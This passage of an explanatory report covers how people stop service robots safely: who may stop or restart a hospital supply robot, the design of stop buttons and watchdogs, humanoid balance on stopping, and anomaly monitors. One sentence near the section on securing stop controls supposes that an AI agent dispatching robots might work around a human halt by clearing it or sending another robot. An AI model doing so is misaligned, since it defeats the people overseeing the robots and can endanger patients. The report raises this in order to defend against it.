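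Something very similar happened at Clapham Common in 2023. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) estimates that about 100 of the 500 passengers got themselves off the train. Commenting on the report, RAIB's chief inspector said that passengers without suitable information or visible action "turned to desperate measures" (RAIB, 2024). London Underground had reviewed the design of the alarm system after Holland Park, as RAIB recommended, but proposed no further action, according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*.

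People who report a problem with a robot need an acknowledgement. Someone who presses the red button can see the wheels stop, but someone who phones about a robot blocking a fire door can't see whether the call has had any effect. If nobody answers, she may try to push the robot clear while its brakes are locked. The supervisor should tell her that the message has arrived, who is coming and roughly when. After an emergency stop, the robot should also show that help is on its way, so that the next passer-by doesn't have to guess.

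### A person whose only job is to stop the robot

Another option is to give the stop control to someone who has no other task. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which professional dancers improvised in physical contact with robot arms. One dancer moved an arm by hand, and a second arm copied the movement beside another dancer. Two team members each took charge of one emergency stop and closely watched the dancers and robots, while other people ran the software, repositioned the arms and directed the dance. The team also agreed how to signal readiness, how to begin and end each exercise, and how to start, shut down and reset the robots.

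Once, the wrong recorded movement replayed and an arm came surprisingly close to a table, so the operator pressed the stop. The arms also froze automatically when a dancer moved them too fast, but a speed limit would not stop a robot performing the wrong movement at a permitted speed. Only someone who knows what the robot is supposed to be doing can notice that error.

The role also calls for judgement under pressure. During one improvisation, a dancer brushed their back against a robot arm while the person at the stop looked on uncomfortably. The dancers were experienced professionals who accepted some risk as part of their work. Pressing the stop too early would have ended the dance, but pressing it too late could have led to an injury. The study did not test how quickly the stop holders reacted or how often they missed something, so it supports the arrangement as sensible practice but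 does not show how well it works.

Constant watching is hard to sustain. Perez notes from research on human oversight that attention declines when people monitor a process that rarely needs them. Two of the recorded improvisations lasted about two minutes each, while a supply robot may run for weeks without trouble. Assigning one watcher to each of twelve robots around the clock would also take 288 hours of work a day.

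A dedicated stop person makes most sense for short periods of higher risk, such as a robot's first days on a ward or its return after an accident. The person should watch only one robot, with a clear view of it and the stop control in hand, and should know its route and next action. A colleague should take over at regular intervals, before the person's attention fades.

### Why people with authority do not use it

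Clear authority does not guarantee that anyone will act. Pilots can abandon an unstable landing approach, and the rules require them to, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites.

On a hospital ward, staff who hesitate to stop a robot probably fear being blamed. A nurse who stops it may visibly delay a delivery, and nobody can be sure what injury she prevented. Perez uses the term "liability sponge", coined by Elish and Hwang, for a person who absorbs the blame for a system without having real control over it. A broad right to stop the robot could make this worse, because after an accident the manufacturer might point out that the nurse could have pressed the button and didn't.

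A written no-blame rule should cover both pressing the stop button and failing to press it. It could read: "Anyone may press the red button if they think the robot might hurt someone or damage something. Nobody will be disciplined or charged for pressing it in good faith, or for failing to press it." The second sentence needs exceptions for deliberate misuse and for anyone assigned to operate the stop. Managers also have to honour the rule the first time a mistaken press delays something important, because staff will judge the rule by how the person who pressed the button is treated.

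Responsibility for a robot can be just as unclear. In many hospitals, the estates department might lease the robots, the pharmacy load them and an outside contractor supervise them. A nurse who notices that a robot keeps hitting door frames may not know whom to tell, and each group can assume that another is dealing with the problem.

California's refinery rules offer a useful model. US federal law assigns emergency shutdowns to qualified operators and gives other employees only a right to refuse work they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A recommendation therefore goes to a specific person who has the power to act on it. A ward can get the same benefit from one phone number that always reaches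 a named person on shift.

Even in a well-organised hospital, a contract can undermine the staff's authority to stop a robot. A lease might let only the vendor take a robot out of service, so the hospital could need the vendor's permission to keep it out of the corridors. The lease might also charge the hospital for downtime that hospital staff cause, or let the vendor's remote team restart a robot that a nurse has just stopped.

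The vendor has a legitimate interest in who repairs the robot and changes its software. The contract can reserve those jobs for the vendor while letting the hospital stop, withdraw or suspend any robot without needing the vendor's consent or paying a fee. It should also bar the vendor from restarting a robot until the hospital agrees.

### An authority table for one supply robot

The table applies these ideas to the supply robot in the invented hospital. In this example, a contractor is the fleet operator and every shift includes one porter trained on the robot. "Restart" means starting the robot again after an emergency stop; anyone who pauses the robot may also end the pause. Anyone standing beside the robot has at least the rights of a bystander, whoever employs them.

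| Role | Pause | Emergency stop | Move aside | Restart | Withdraw | Suspend the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Yes | Yes | Only to free someone | No | Ask staff | No |
| Site staff | Yes | Yes | Only to free someone or clear an emergency route | No | Yes | Recommend |
| Trained porter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after inspecting the robot | Yes | Recommend |
| Supervisor | Yes, remotely | Yes, remotely | Yes, with a view of the area | Only after the porter agrees | Yes | Yes, until the fleet operator decides |
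| Fleet operator | Through the supervisor | Through the supervisor | Through the supervisor | Through the supervisor | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturer | On site only | On site only | No | No | Recommend | Recommend |
| Site owner (hospital management) | On site only | On site only | Through the porter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public authority | On site only | On site only | No | No | Order, within its legal powers | Order, within its legal powers |

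Moving the robot requires more caution than stopping it, because the cabinet is heavy and may still be tangled in something. The exceptions are for emergencies in which waiting for the porter would be worse than moving it. Any nurse may take a robot out of service, since the hospital loses only one robot's work while somebody checks it.

Suspending the fleet disrupts every ward, so most staff can only recommend it. The supervisor, however, can order a temporary suspension, because a dangerous software fault may affect all twelve robots at three in the morning, when no manager is available. The order should state which robots it covers, what prompted it and what would end it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, a US court blocked a drilling ban that it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". A hospital can suspend its own robots without a court's approval, but the porters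 who carry out the order still need to know what it covers.

The table makes the right to stop wide and the right to restart narrow because the two decisions require different levels of certainty. Let p be the chance that the robot will cause an injury unless it stops, H the cost of that injury and C the cost of a needless stop. If stopping would prevent the injury, it is worthwhile when:

p × H > C, or p > C / H

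If a needless stop costs £10 and an injury costs £5,000 (invented figures), stopping the robot is justified when the risk of injury is above 0.2%, or 1 in 500. A visitor who sees a robot pressing against a wheelchair can be confident that the risk is higher than that. Restarting is justified only when the remaining risk is below the same threshold, which a porter can't know until he has inspected the robot.

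The case for letting many people stop a robot weakens as needless stops become more expensive. If the robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre and a needless stop costs £500, the threshold for stopping it rises to 1 in 10, and a visitor cannot know this. The hospital could restrict who can use the stop button, but it would be safer to send urgent blood with a person.

Aviation regulators similarly ground aircraft more readily than they return them to service. In March 2019, Chinese, European and US authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of one another, on preliminary evidence from two crashes. The US regulator lifted its ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrective work each aircraft needed before flying again.

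If only a few people may restart a robot, one of them must be available when it needs restarting. If the only person who can restart it is an engineer who works on weekdays, pressing the stop button on Friday evening puts the robot out of use until Monday, and staff will soon become reluctant to press it. The hospital therefore needs a porter trained to restart the robot on every shift, including nights and weekends, and someone to cover when that porter is away.

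## Designing the stop control and the state the robot stops in

A video that spread online in March 2026 showed a humanoid robot dancing beside diners at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. The robot hit a table and scattered chopsticks and condiments. One employee grabbed it from behind while searching her phone, apparently for its controls. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) reports that two colleagues joined her and that all three had to keep ducking its sauce-covered hands. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that the robot carried on for another minute.

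Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*. The company said that the movements were preprogrammed and that the robot was closer to a table than usual at a guest's request. An employee said that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance and that the damage was a few spilled sauces.

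The two accounts are compatible, and neither involves a fault, so software that checked only for faults would have let the dance continue. The robot needed a sensor that stopped it when something came within reach of its arms, or a control that the employee could operate while holding on to the robot. Viewers asked for the control, and Tangermann, in *Robot Goes Berserk in California Restaurant, Dragged Away by Staff*, quotes one who wanted to know why there was no "big red power off button on its back".

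It is unclear which model the restaurant used, but the 2025 manual for a comparable dancing humanoid, the X2 from the Chinese company AgiBot, shows how awkward a stop can be. The X2 is 1.31 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg. Its operator stops it by pressing L1, R1 and Create together on a handheld games-console controller. Holding L1 and Create while tapping the triangle button makes the robot wave its left arm, so an operator who fumbles the stop could start a wave instead. The phone app also has an emergency stop, but it requires a second confirmation.

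Both routes make every joint go limp, so the robot collapses. AgiBot therefore tells users to keep a protective frame around it and to save the emergency stop for real emergencies. The confirmation step makes sense because a stray tap would otherwise drop the robot, but it fits badly with ISO's principle that nobody should have to think through the effects of an emergency stop before using it.

A red button on the X2's back would be much quicker to use, but pressing it would drop the 35 kg robot beside a table of boiling broth. The designer therefore has to choose the control together with the state it puts the robot in.

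### Comparing the controls

| Control | Who can reach it | Speed | How it can fail | Likely misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | Anyone beside it | Immediate within arm's reach, slow if the robot is driving away | Faces away from the person, or something covers it | Pranks, or routine pauses |
| Wireless button | Whoever carries it | About a second | Flat battery, lost signal, left in a drawer | Pressing it without seeing where the robot is |
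| Phone app | Staff who have it installed and paired | Many seconds from a locked phone | Phone, network or software fault | Choosing the wrong robot or the wrong command |
| Wall switch | Anyone who knows where it is | Depends on the walk | Lost link to the robot | Stopping every robot in the area because of one |
| Voice or gesture | Anyone within earshot or view | About a second, if the robot recognises it | Noise, accents, poor light | Other people's conversation setting it off |
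| Remote command | The supervisor | About a second, once aware of the problem | Lost network, no view of the robot | Stopping the wrong robot, or an intruder's command |

A buyer should ask what happens when a wireless control's battery dies. On the research robot at the University of Hertfordshire, losing the connection to the wireless button triggers an emergency stop. This causes some needless stops, but the robot can't drive around with a dead button. AgiBot warns that a low battery in the X2's controller may prevent the operator from changing modes, and that the robot may then fall.

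The table also shows why a phone app should never be the only emergency stop. An employee has to unlock the phone, open the app, find the right robot and press the right command, perhaps with wet hands. An app is good enough for pausing a robot between tables.

Most people will shout "stop" at a robot whether or not it can respond, so it would be better if it did, as long as the shout only paused it. A passing conversation might trigger the command, and a noisy dining room might drown it out. The X2 manual's table of voice actions includes walking, waving and blinking but no way to stop. Voice commands on the X2 also rank below the controller and the app, and they need a network connection and, in the version the manual describes, a separate paired microphone.

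Most sites need both a button on the robot and a remote command. When a robot performs among diners, an attendant should also wear a wireless button. Rainbow Robotics' *E‑Stop Basics* describes a robot with both a button and a remote stop, either of which cuts the power. The company tells users to keep the stop within reach during all first tests and, before driving the robot, to check that the stop halts motion.

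### Where the button goes

A person should be able to press the stop button without stepping into the robot's path. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* explains that Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, has its physical button at the rear. This keeps people away from the front, but if Spot is walking towards someone, they have to get round it and bend down to reach the button. On a cabinet-shaped robot, a button near each corner would put at least one within reach from any side.

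The height of the stop button is a compromise between standing and seated users. A button on top of a waist-high cabinet suits a standing nurse, but a wheelchair user whose footrests are already against the robot may be half a metre away and unable to lean over it. Buttons on the sides, roughly 0.8 to 1 metre above the floor, should suit more people. The manufacturer can check this by asking wheelchair users to try the buttons, including when they are trapped between the robot and a wall.

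Children can reach a button at that height too. Moving it higher would put it out of reach of small children but also of many wheelchair users, and a child's needless press usually requires only a visit from a porter. Since children will press it, the robot has to be able to stop safely at any moment. The button should also be large enough to hit with a palm or fist, for people who can't grip or aim well.

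The stop button is usually marked in red on yellow, and a label such as "Press to stop – anyone may use this" makes it clear that visitors may press it. The Haidilao robot wore an apron, and anyone who dresses up a robot should check that the costume doesn't hide its buttons or block its sensors.

### What a person cannot stop in time

The distance a robot travels after a problem begins depends on its speed v, the delay t before it starts to brake, and its deceleration a:

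d = v × t + v² / (2a)

A hypothetical robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 0.72 metres to brake. The rest of its stopping distance depends on who or what starts the stop.

| What starts the stop | Delay before braking | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own scanner | 0.2 s | 0.96 m |
| A person nearby who notices, decides and reaches the button | 6 s | 7.9 m |
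| Someone who has to find an app | 30 s | 36.7 m |

Brakes twice as strong would shorten each stopping distance by 0.36 metres, which is more than a third of the distance with the scanner but only 1% of the distance with the app.

Even the automatic stop leaves little margin. If a child steps out one metre ahead and stands still, the robot stops 4 centimetres short of the child. If the child keeps walking towards it, the robot hits them. A robot moving at this speed needs to detect people from much further away, or slow down near corners and doors where it can't.

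Designers cannot rely on a person to stop the robot when a collision is only a second or two away, the robot is about to drive off a step, or a tall robot has started to tip. They have to prevent these accidents with sensors, lower speeds, barriers or a more stable shape.

A robot that stays in one place can be just as quick. An arm moving at 2 metres per second (another invented figure) crosses half a metre in a quarter of a second. At Haidilao, no employee could have stopped the first blow to the table once it began, but a stop button within reach could have spared them most of the following minute.

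### Stopping when the signal disappears

A remote stop command is useless if it never arrives. Designers therefore add a watchdog, so that the robot may move only while it keeps receiving a signal that all is well. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* documents how this works on Spot:

1. A program tells the robot which endpoints to expect and how long each may stay silent. An endpoint is a device or program outside the robot that has to keep in touch, such as the operator's tablet.
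2. Each endpoint registers with the robot.
3. The endpoints check in at regular intervals. Each time, the robot supplies a number, and the endpoint must return it with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer does not reset the timer.
4. If an endpoint stays silent past its limit, the robot turns off its motors.

An endpoint can also trigger one of two kinds of stop when it checks in. "CUT" removes motor power immediately, while "SETTLE_THEN_CUT" makes the robot try to stop and sit down first. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends settling first where possible, because Spot drops if it loses power abruptly. The physical button at the rear cuts power without settling the robot, so a bystander who presses it can't choose the gentler stop available to the operator with the tablet.

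The check-in shows that a program is running and can reach the robot, but not that anyone is paying attention, because a tablet on an unattended desk can also answer. If the site depends on a person's attention, the tablet could require that person to hold a button down or respond every few minutes, though people soon learn to respond without looking.

The protection also depends heavily on the settings. Spot accepts a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds (over 18 hours) on its main endpoint. Since software version 3.3, it can also run without this service. An auditor who is told that a robot "has a watchdog" should ask for the timeout and a demonstration.

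#### Choosing the timeout

A short timeout limits how far the robot travels without a link, but it also makes the robot stop for brief Wi-Fi dropouts. Suppose each of a hospital's twelve robots loses its connection for more than 1 second twenty times a day, and for more than 5 seconds twice a day (invented figures). With a 1-second timeout, the fleet makes 240 needless stops a day. If each stop takes a porter two minutes, that is eight hours of work. With a 5-second timeout, there are 24 stops and 48 minutes of work, but a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 6.7 metres before it comes to rest, compared with 1.9 metres with the 1-second timeout.

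Better network coverage would improve both figures, and it should be tried before debating the length of the timeout. The robot could also restart by itself after a brief loss of connection, as it does after an ordinary pause, so that only long losses need a porter. The longer timeout is easier to accept in a corridor with staff close by, because the scanner still works without the network and a nurse can still press the stop button.

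The robot can also respond to a lost connection in stages. Spot's newer system lets an operator attach several actions to one timer. The example in Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* records the loss after 10 seconds, starts an automatic return after 15, turns off the motors after 25 and shuts down the robot after 60. Retracing its route may bring the robot back into coverage instead of leaving it in a dead spot. But the robot then walks while nobody can command it, which may conflict with the EU rule that a robot must not operate while its supervisory function is inactive.

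These timers can also disappear when control passes to another program. An operator can tie a timer to a lease, the token that gives one program control of Spot. The robot then deletes the timer when it issues the next lease. A second operator who takes over without setting a new timer could have less protection than the first and not know it.

### Why a walking robot cannot simply lose power

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its computer keeps adjusting its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall. Unlike a wheeled cabinet, which stays upright without electricity, it must keep its balance control running to remain in a safe state.

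Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The usual methods for certifying machines assume that a machine is safe once its power is removed. The four researchers, all at Siemens, built a conventional safety system around a humanoid to find out where those methods fail.

The robot, a Unitree G1, carried small cubes between two workstations in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone who breaks it) guarded the open side. If someone crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless stop command. The robot then had to come to a balanced standstill and stay there until a person reset the system. It had to do the same if the wireless link failed.

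The researchers broke that link by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its cable or stopping the safety controller. They tried each of the four methods three times, and in all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A robot that failed to stop safely one time in five would still succeed in all twelve trials about 7% of the time. The researchers left it to later work to assess how reliable the other stops are, including those that begin when someone enters the cell while the robot is walking.

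The robot stayed within range of a single access point, so its timeout could be short. A hospital robot moves between many access points and may lose contact for longer each time it switches.

#### How much room a humanoid needs

A standard formula gives the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard behind it:

S = K × T + C

K is a person's approach speed, fixed at 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the time from detection to standstill. C allows for how far a hand or arm can get through before the curtain detects it.

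Ding and colleagues put T at about 1.1 seconds in the worst case, most of which is the time the robot takes to stop its legs. That requires a distance of at least 1.76 metres before adding C, already more than the shorter side of their cell. Their total appears to use the normal network delay of up to 39 milliseconds. With the longest delay their watchdog allows, 192 milliseconds, T rises to nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance to about 2 metres. The distance must be greater still if the robot is walking towards the person.

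There is a limit to how quickly a walking humanoid can stop safely. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it usually has to finish the step first. Stopping too abruptly can knock it off balance and may cause the injury the stop was meant to prevent. This is a strong reason for restaurants to keep guests well away from a moving humanoid, however good its stop control is.

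#### What remained uncertified

The curtain and the safety controller use certified components, and engineers can use established methods to estimate how often they will fail. But the robot's computer is an ordinary commercial one without a safety rating. Ding and colleagues installed standard industrial control software on it to receive the stop order, and that software has to rely on the manufacturer's own balancing program, whose failure rate nobody has established.

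For comparison, the study cites a Siemens design for an ordinary machine, in which two monitored switches cut the power, with an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. No practical number of trials could show that a balancing program is that reliable. Researchers are also training software to predict when a humanoid is about to lose the ability to stop safely. Ding and colleagues think this software could reduce the risk, but it produces probabilities rather than the proof that certification requires.

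A standing humanoid is also safe only while its battery lasts. AgiBot warns that the X2 may collapse when its battery runs out. To switch it off without a hoist, the operator has to seat it on a bench 35 to 40 centimetres high, or lower it to the ground with the help of one or two people. A restaurant that runs such a robot needs staff who can do this once the robot has stopped moving. Spot, by contrast, can sit down by itself and then needs no power to stay there.

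### Ramps, lifts, doorways and hot soup

Wheels make stopping much easier, but a wheeled robot can still stop in a bad place, such as a ramp, where gravity works against the brakes on the way down. A slope of 1 in 12, common on wheelchair ramps, reduces downhill deceleration by about 0.81 metres per second squared. If the robot in the earlier example can manage at most 1 metre per second squared on the flat, it has only 0.19 left going downhill, and its braking distance from 1.2 metres per second grows from 0.72 to 3.9 metres. From 0.5 metres per second it would need about 0.7 metres, so the robot should slow down before it reaches the ramp. The brakes must also hold the robot on the ramp with the power off and a full load on board.

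An immediate stop may be the wrong response on stairs. Lenovo tells users of one of its robots that if it has trouble during an autonomous climb, they should switch to manual control, steer it to the middle of the staircase and then guide it to level ground. This requires a trained person holding the controller, so such a robot should not be sent up a public staircase unaccompanied.

In a lift, closing the doors may cut off the network. A watchdog that stops the robot after 5 seconds without a connection would then stop it on most trips. If only a person can reset the robot, it will ride up and down until someone gets in. A longer limit while the robot is standing still avoids this and adds little risk, since a stationary robot does little harm. The robot should also check before entering that there is room to fit fully inside, so that it doesn't stop between the doors.

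If a supervisor pauses the robot as it passes through a fire door, the designer can have it creep forward another metre and halt on the far side. An emergency stop must take effect at once, even in the doorway, because whoever pressed the button may have seen a trapped hand. A protective stop must also take effect at once. Staff then need to know how to move the robot out of the doorway.

Stopping a robot that carries hot liquid can itself cause an injury. When the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, soup in a bowl 20 centimetres across rises about 1 centimetre at the front edge, and a sudden stop can briefly double that. At 3 metres per second squared, the soup rises 3 centimetres and briefly 6. Gentler braking reduces the slosh but lengthens the stopping distance, so the better solution is to drive more slowly. At 0.6 metres per second, with braking of only 0.5 metres per second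 squared and the same 0.2-second delay, the robot stops in 0.48 metres. This is half the original distance, and the soup rises only half as far as it does when braking at 1 metre per second squared. A lid also helps prevent spills.

### Keeping the stop independent and secure

The stop button and the scanner should connect directly to the safety controller, because the planning software may be the reason the robot needs to stop. If the stop command has to pass through that software and the software crashes, the robot could keep driving on its last instruction while the command waits in a queue.

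Two ways of stopping a robot can seem independent but share a weak point. The G1 in the Siemens study had its own obstacle sensor, which could stop it before it hit something. The researchers left that sensor out of their safety case because they had not shown that it was independent of the rest of the robot. A hospital should likewise check what its app, wireless button and remote command depend on. If they share one Wi-Fi network, a single failure could disable all three.

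A stop should also outrank every other command. On the X2, the controller takes priority over the app, and the app over voice. The manual makes no exception for stopping, so it is unclear what happens if one person presses stop in the app while another is driving with the controller.

An outsider on the network could forge a stop or block a real one. Spot's check-in is meant to show that the link is live, but it does not verify the sender, since anyone who reads the public documentation knows how to flip the digits. Authentication requires a secret, such as a password or a digital key.

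If an attacker jams the network, a stop command never arrives, but a robot with a watchdog stops by itself because its check-ins also fail. The attacker can still halt the service, which is a serious nuisance in a hospital but usually better than having twelve robots that nobody can stop remotely.

If the stop control requires authentication, an expired password or key could lock out a supervisor in an emergency. The fleet operator should renew keys well before they expire and give supervisors a phone number for someone on site.

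Permission to change the stop settings needs tighter control than permission to stop the robot. On Spot, loading a new configuration clears the robot's registered endpoints and has the same effect as ordering an immediate power cut, so a careless update could make a walking robot collapse. A program can also remove a timer. Tighter control matters more if an AI agent assigns the robots' tasks, because the agent may work around a halt, for instance by clearing it or sending a second robot to finish the delivery. The agent's account should not be able to reset a stop or alter a watchdog, and a halt on a corridor should apply to every robot that might use that corridor.

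## Detecting abnormal behaviour and alerting people

At night, there may be nobody near enough in a service corridor to see a robot go wrong, so the first person to learn of a problem may be a supervisor reading an alert. EU law requires such alerts wherever a supervisory function is relevant. The monitor needs to detect hazards such as a robot dragging a patient's drip stand without sounding every few minutes, because the supervisor would soon stop checking the alerts.

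### What simple rules can catch

A fleet operator can detect many problems with rules that compare one measurement with a limit. These rules need little computation, and a supervisor can easily see why one has triggered.

| Problem | Simple rule: alert when... | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A battery, motor or sensor reading leaves its normal range | A broken sensor that still gives plausible readings |
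| Lost position | The scanner's view stops matching the map | A robot that mistakes one corridor for an identical one |
| No progress | The robot gets no closer to its destination for a set time | Steady progress towards the wrong destination |
| Leaving the permitted area | The robot's position crosses a boundary on the map | A closure that nobody has added to the map |
| Unusual force or speed | Motor effort or speed passes a limit | A light snag, such as a drip line |
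| Normal movement in the wrong place | No general rule exists | Most cases that nobody anticipated |

The time limit in the no-progress rule should depend on where the robot is. *WildOS* (2026), a study of a robot that searches for objects outdoors, counted the robot as stuck if it got no closer to its goal for more than 60 seconds while staying within a 10-metre radius. The radius distinguishes a robot going back and forth from one taking a deliberate detour. An operator then drove the robot about 5 metres along the right path and handed control back. In a hospital, 60 seconds would be too short beside a busy lift, where every long wait would trigger an alert, and too long in a fire doorway.

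A problem is hardest to detect when the robot is moving normally but in the wrong place. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in September 2022, a delivery robot hesitated at police tape and then drove into a crime scene. Its motors and speed may have been normal, and the pavement was probably within its permitted area until the police closed it.

A vision-language model, which can describe pictures and answer questions about them, might recognise police tape without a rule written for it. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) tested such a model on a patrol robot. The model was right in 114 of 125 trials, but it responded 2.5 to 25.2 seconds after the camera took the picture. A robot moving at 0.8 metres per second covers 2 to 20 metres in that time, so the model could help a supervisor understand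 a scene but could not prevent a collision.

### Monitors for robots driven by neural networks

A monitor can check a conventional robot by comparing its movements with its planned route. Some newer robots have no separate plan to check, because a neural network trained on recordings of people doing the task turns camera images directly into movements. For these robots, researchers add a monitor that calculates an anomaly score, which rises as a run looks less like a successful one.

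Monitors calculate this score in different ways. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which combines two signs of trouble: camera images unlike those from successful runs, and uncertainty about the robot's next movement. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many possible next movements from the network and checks whether they cluster around a few options or scatter.

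Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe another monitor, FoMo-FD, in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. It learns what the camera normally shows a moment after each commanded movement, then scores how much the actual image differs. On a delivery robot, the same idea could detect when the wheels are turning but the view isn't changing.

#### Setting the threshold

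The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers often choose the threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs only successful runs. Huang and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Record N successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. Sort these peak scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and take the peak in position (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

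With 19 successful runs and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th-lowest peak. If the next successful run is like the other 19, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. To hold false alarms to 1% of runs, the fleet operator needs data from at least 99 successful runs.

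The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never sounded an alarm would satisfy it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own monitor. It adds that the guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of calibration runs, so a monitor calibrated on a particular set may raise more false alarms than the guarantee promises.

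The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. According to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), changing surroundings, operators' behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift can break this assumption. Testing again later is one way to check it. *RAPT* (2026) set the thresholds for a walking humanoid from three one-minute runs and recorded half of the longer normal test runs the next day. A hospital robot will run for months, so its operator should repeat the check regularly and recalibrate after any change to the robot or the building.

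### How well the monitors performed

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks, and two real ones, in which an arm folded a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. They calibrated it on 50 successful runs of each simulated task and 10 of each real one. They then tested it on 1,500 simulated runs and 40 real ones, most with altered objects or starting positions.

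Averaged across the five tasks, FIPER flagged 92% of failed runs, typically after 30% of the time allowed for the task. It also flagged 35% of successful runs. With a stricter threshold, it flagged only 16% of successful runs, but it caught only 72% of failures and warned later, after 47% of the allowed time.

Only the stricter threshold has the conformal guarantee. The researchers set it to allow false alarms in 1% to 10% of runs, but the actual rate was higher because the altered conditions no longer resembled the calibration runs. FIPER also relies on requiring both signs of trouble before it raises an alarm. When either sign alone could trigger one, the more sensitive version caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

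Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD on four tasks related to surgery, two in simulation and two on a real surgical research robot. Of the 320 failures, 90 occurred naturally and the researchers caused the other 230, for instance by moving tissue or freezing the camera picture. Using the robot's wrist camera, the main version detected 95.6% of failures and gave false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Over four training runs with different random starting points, it detected an average of 93.4% of failures and gave false alarms in 4.7% of successful runs. These averages are a fairer guide to what another team would get.

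When FoMo-FD detected a failure, it did so on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began. A robot moving at 0.8 metres per second would travel about 0.8 metres in that time, compared with 2.4 metres in the time the nurse in the drip line example took to notice the problem.

### How far the tests are from a hospital corridor

None of these tests took place among patients and visitors going about their day. Most involved a robot arm repeating one short task at a fixed station. Only the robot pushing the chair drove around, and it was tested in 20 runs.

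The tests also define failure differently from how a hospital would. FIPER predicts whether the robot will fail to complete its task, but a supply robot that drags a drip stand to the storeroom has still completed its task. If the calibration data include that delivery as a success, the monitor will treat dragging a drip stand as normal. A hospital would need to label runs by whether the robot disturbed anyone or anything along the way, as well as by whether the supplies arrived.

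A failure monitor can perform much worse on unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* (2025) trained one on the internal values of the robot's neural network during successful and failed runs, and tested it on a real robot arm with 13 tasks and 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The monitor gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one 87% of the time for tasks in the training data and 64% of the time for new tasks. Guessing would give 50%.

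*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on real robots, with clutter, different lighting and new objects. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. For one robot network, SAFE scored 0.41, while calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73. That comparison is somewhat harsh, because more than half the runs failed and SAFE's average includes thresholds that few people would choose. Training and calibrating under deliberately varied conditions raised SAFE's score to 0.54, still below 0.73. For a second network, it raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. A hospital should at least include visiting hours, night shifts and wet floors in its calibration runs.

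Tests in simulation can also make a monitor look more reliable than it is. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026), monitors for a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels detected at least 99.3% of failures in simulation. In physical models of the vessels, the predicted risk also rose during successful runs, often past the warning threshold.

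Results from physical robots are more encouraging. In 40 real trials of a packing task, *RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 15 of 18 failures and never triggered a recovery needlessly. But 40 trials are too few to rule out a troublesome false-alarm rate. A monitor that gave a false alarm in 7% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 40 trials.

Learned monitors should supplement simple rules, because each can catch what the other misses. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), a camera-based monitor failed to flag a robot arm's collision with a door handle, but a force limit might have caught it.

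### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alerts when real problems are rare. Suppose a hypothetical fleet runs for 200 robot-hours a day and has 2 events a day that need a person. The monitor detects 90% of these events and gives one false alarm every 10 robot-hours. The supervisor then receives an average of 1.8 real alerts and 20 false ones a day, so only about 8% of alerts are real.

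A stricter threshold might catch 70% of events and give one false alarm every 50 robot-hours. The supervisor would then receive 1.4 real alerts and 4 false ones a day, so 26% of alerts would be real. This avoids 16 unnecessary checks a day but misses two more real events every five days. Missing those events may be acceptable when a robot is stuck outside a storeroom but not when it is caught on a patient's lines, so each type of event should have its own threshold.

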